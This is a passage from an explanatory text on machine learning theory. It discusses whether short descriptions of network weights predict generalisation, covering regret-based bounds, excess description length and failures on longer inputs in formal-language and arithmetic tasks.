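Large language models are trained on far more data per bit of description. The models Qiu and colleagues encoded, for example, took less than 0.2 bits per training token. But tokens cannot be counted as separate examples in the simple Occam bound, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

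### Regret as a measure of generalisation

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues try to derive a guarantee from the regret, which is the length of a prequential code minus the final network's loss on the training labels. They split a pool of examples at random into training and test sets. Their prior is the distribution over weights that training would produce. Because this distribution depends on which images are in the training set, and a valid prior must be fixed before the split, they encode the split as well as the weights.

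Because of the extra bits, the guarantee cannot rule out a test error of 100 percent, however small the regret is. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits. Anyone who knows the split can also describe labels that are right for every training image and wrong for every test image. The guarantee fails in the same way for any other sizes of the two sets, and for the version of the theorem that covers random training.

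Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error. The best rival measure had a correlation of 0.72, and an estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.08. The regret also correlated strongly with the gap across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100.

These correlations do not show that short descriptions of weights cause good generalisation. The regret is essentially the summed loss on labels before the network trains on them, minus the loss on the same labels afterwards, so it closely resembles the generalisation gap it is supposed to predict. The experiments also did not measure sparsity.

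### Separating memorised from general information

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead of the training loss:

excess description length = prequential code length − n × test loss per example.

Suppose a network memorises 1,000 random binary labels but predicts new ones at chance. The prequential code takes about 1,000 bits, the final training loss is zero, and the test loss is one bit per label. The regret is then 1,000 bits, while the excess description length is zero because it excludes information that the network memorised but cannot use on new data.

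Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Training for too long can violate this condition. They also show that the average excess per example equals the average loss on new data during training minus the final loss on new data. The excess therefore measures how much the network improved, but computing it requires test data, and it cannot predict the improvement.

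Rare patterns have little effect on average loss. Learning a rule that saves one bit on 1 percent of inputs reduces that loss by only 0.01 bits per example. A network can also need extra weights for such a rule, and pruning may remove those weights with little effect on average loss. The paper illustrates these points with simplified models and does not compare sparse networks with dense ones.

### Short rules that fail on different data

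The Occam bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The formal-language tests included strings longer than any in training, so a short description does not guarantee success on them.

In an example from Yang and colleagues' paper on recursive language models, the training data are all binary strings of up to four digits, and the task is to recognise zeros followed by an equal number of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits the data perfectly and may be shorter than one that counts digits, in which case MDL would select the list. But the list rejects every longer string that qualifies, such as 000111.

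They also trained transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions. One model read the entire written calculation at each step, while another read only the subproblem it was solving. Both answered at least 99.6 percent of questions correctly when the calculations were no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, the first model's accuracy fell to 24.5 percent, while the second's stayed at 99.3 percent. Neither model was trained to minimise a description length, but the gap shows how a rule that fits the training data can depend on context that later changes. Limiting what the model could read prevented this failure without making its weights sparse.
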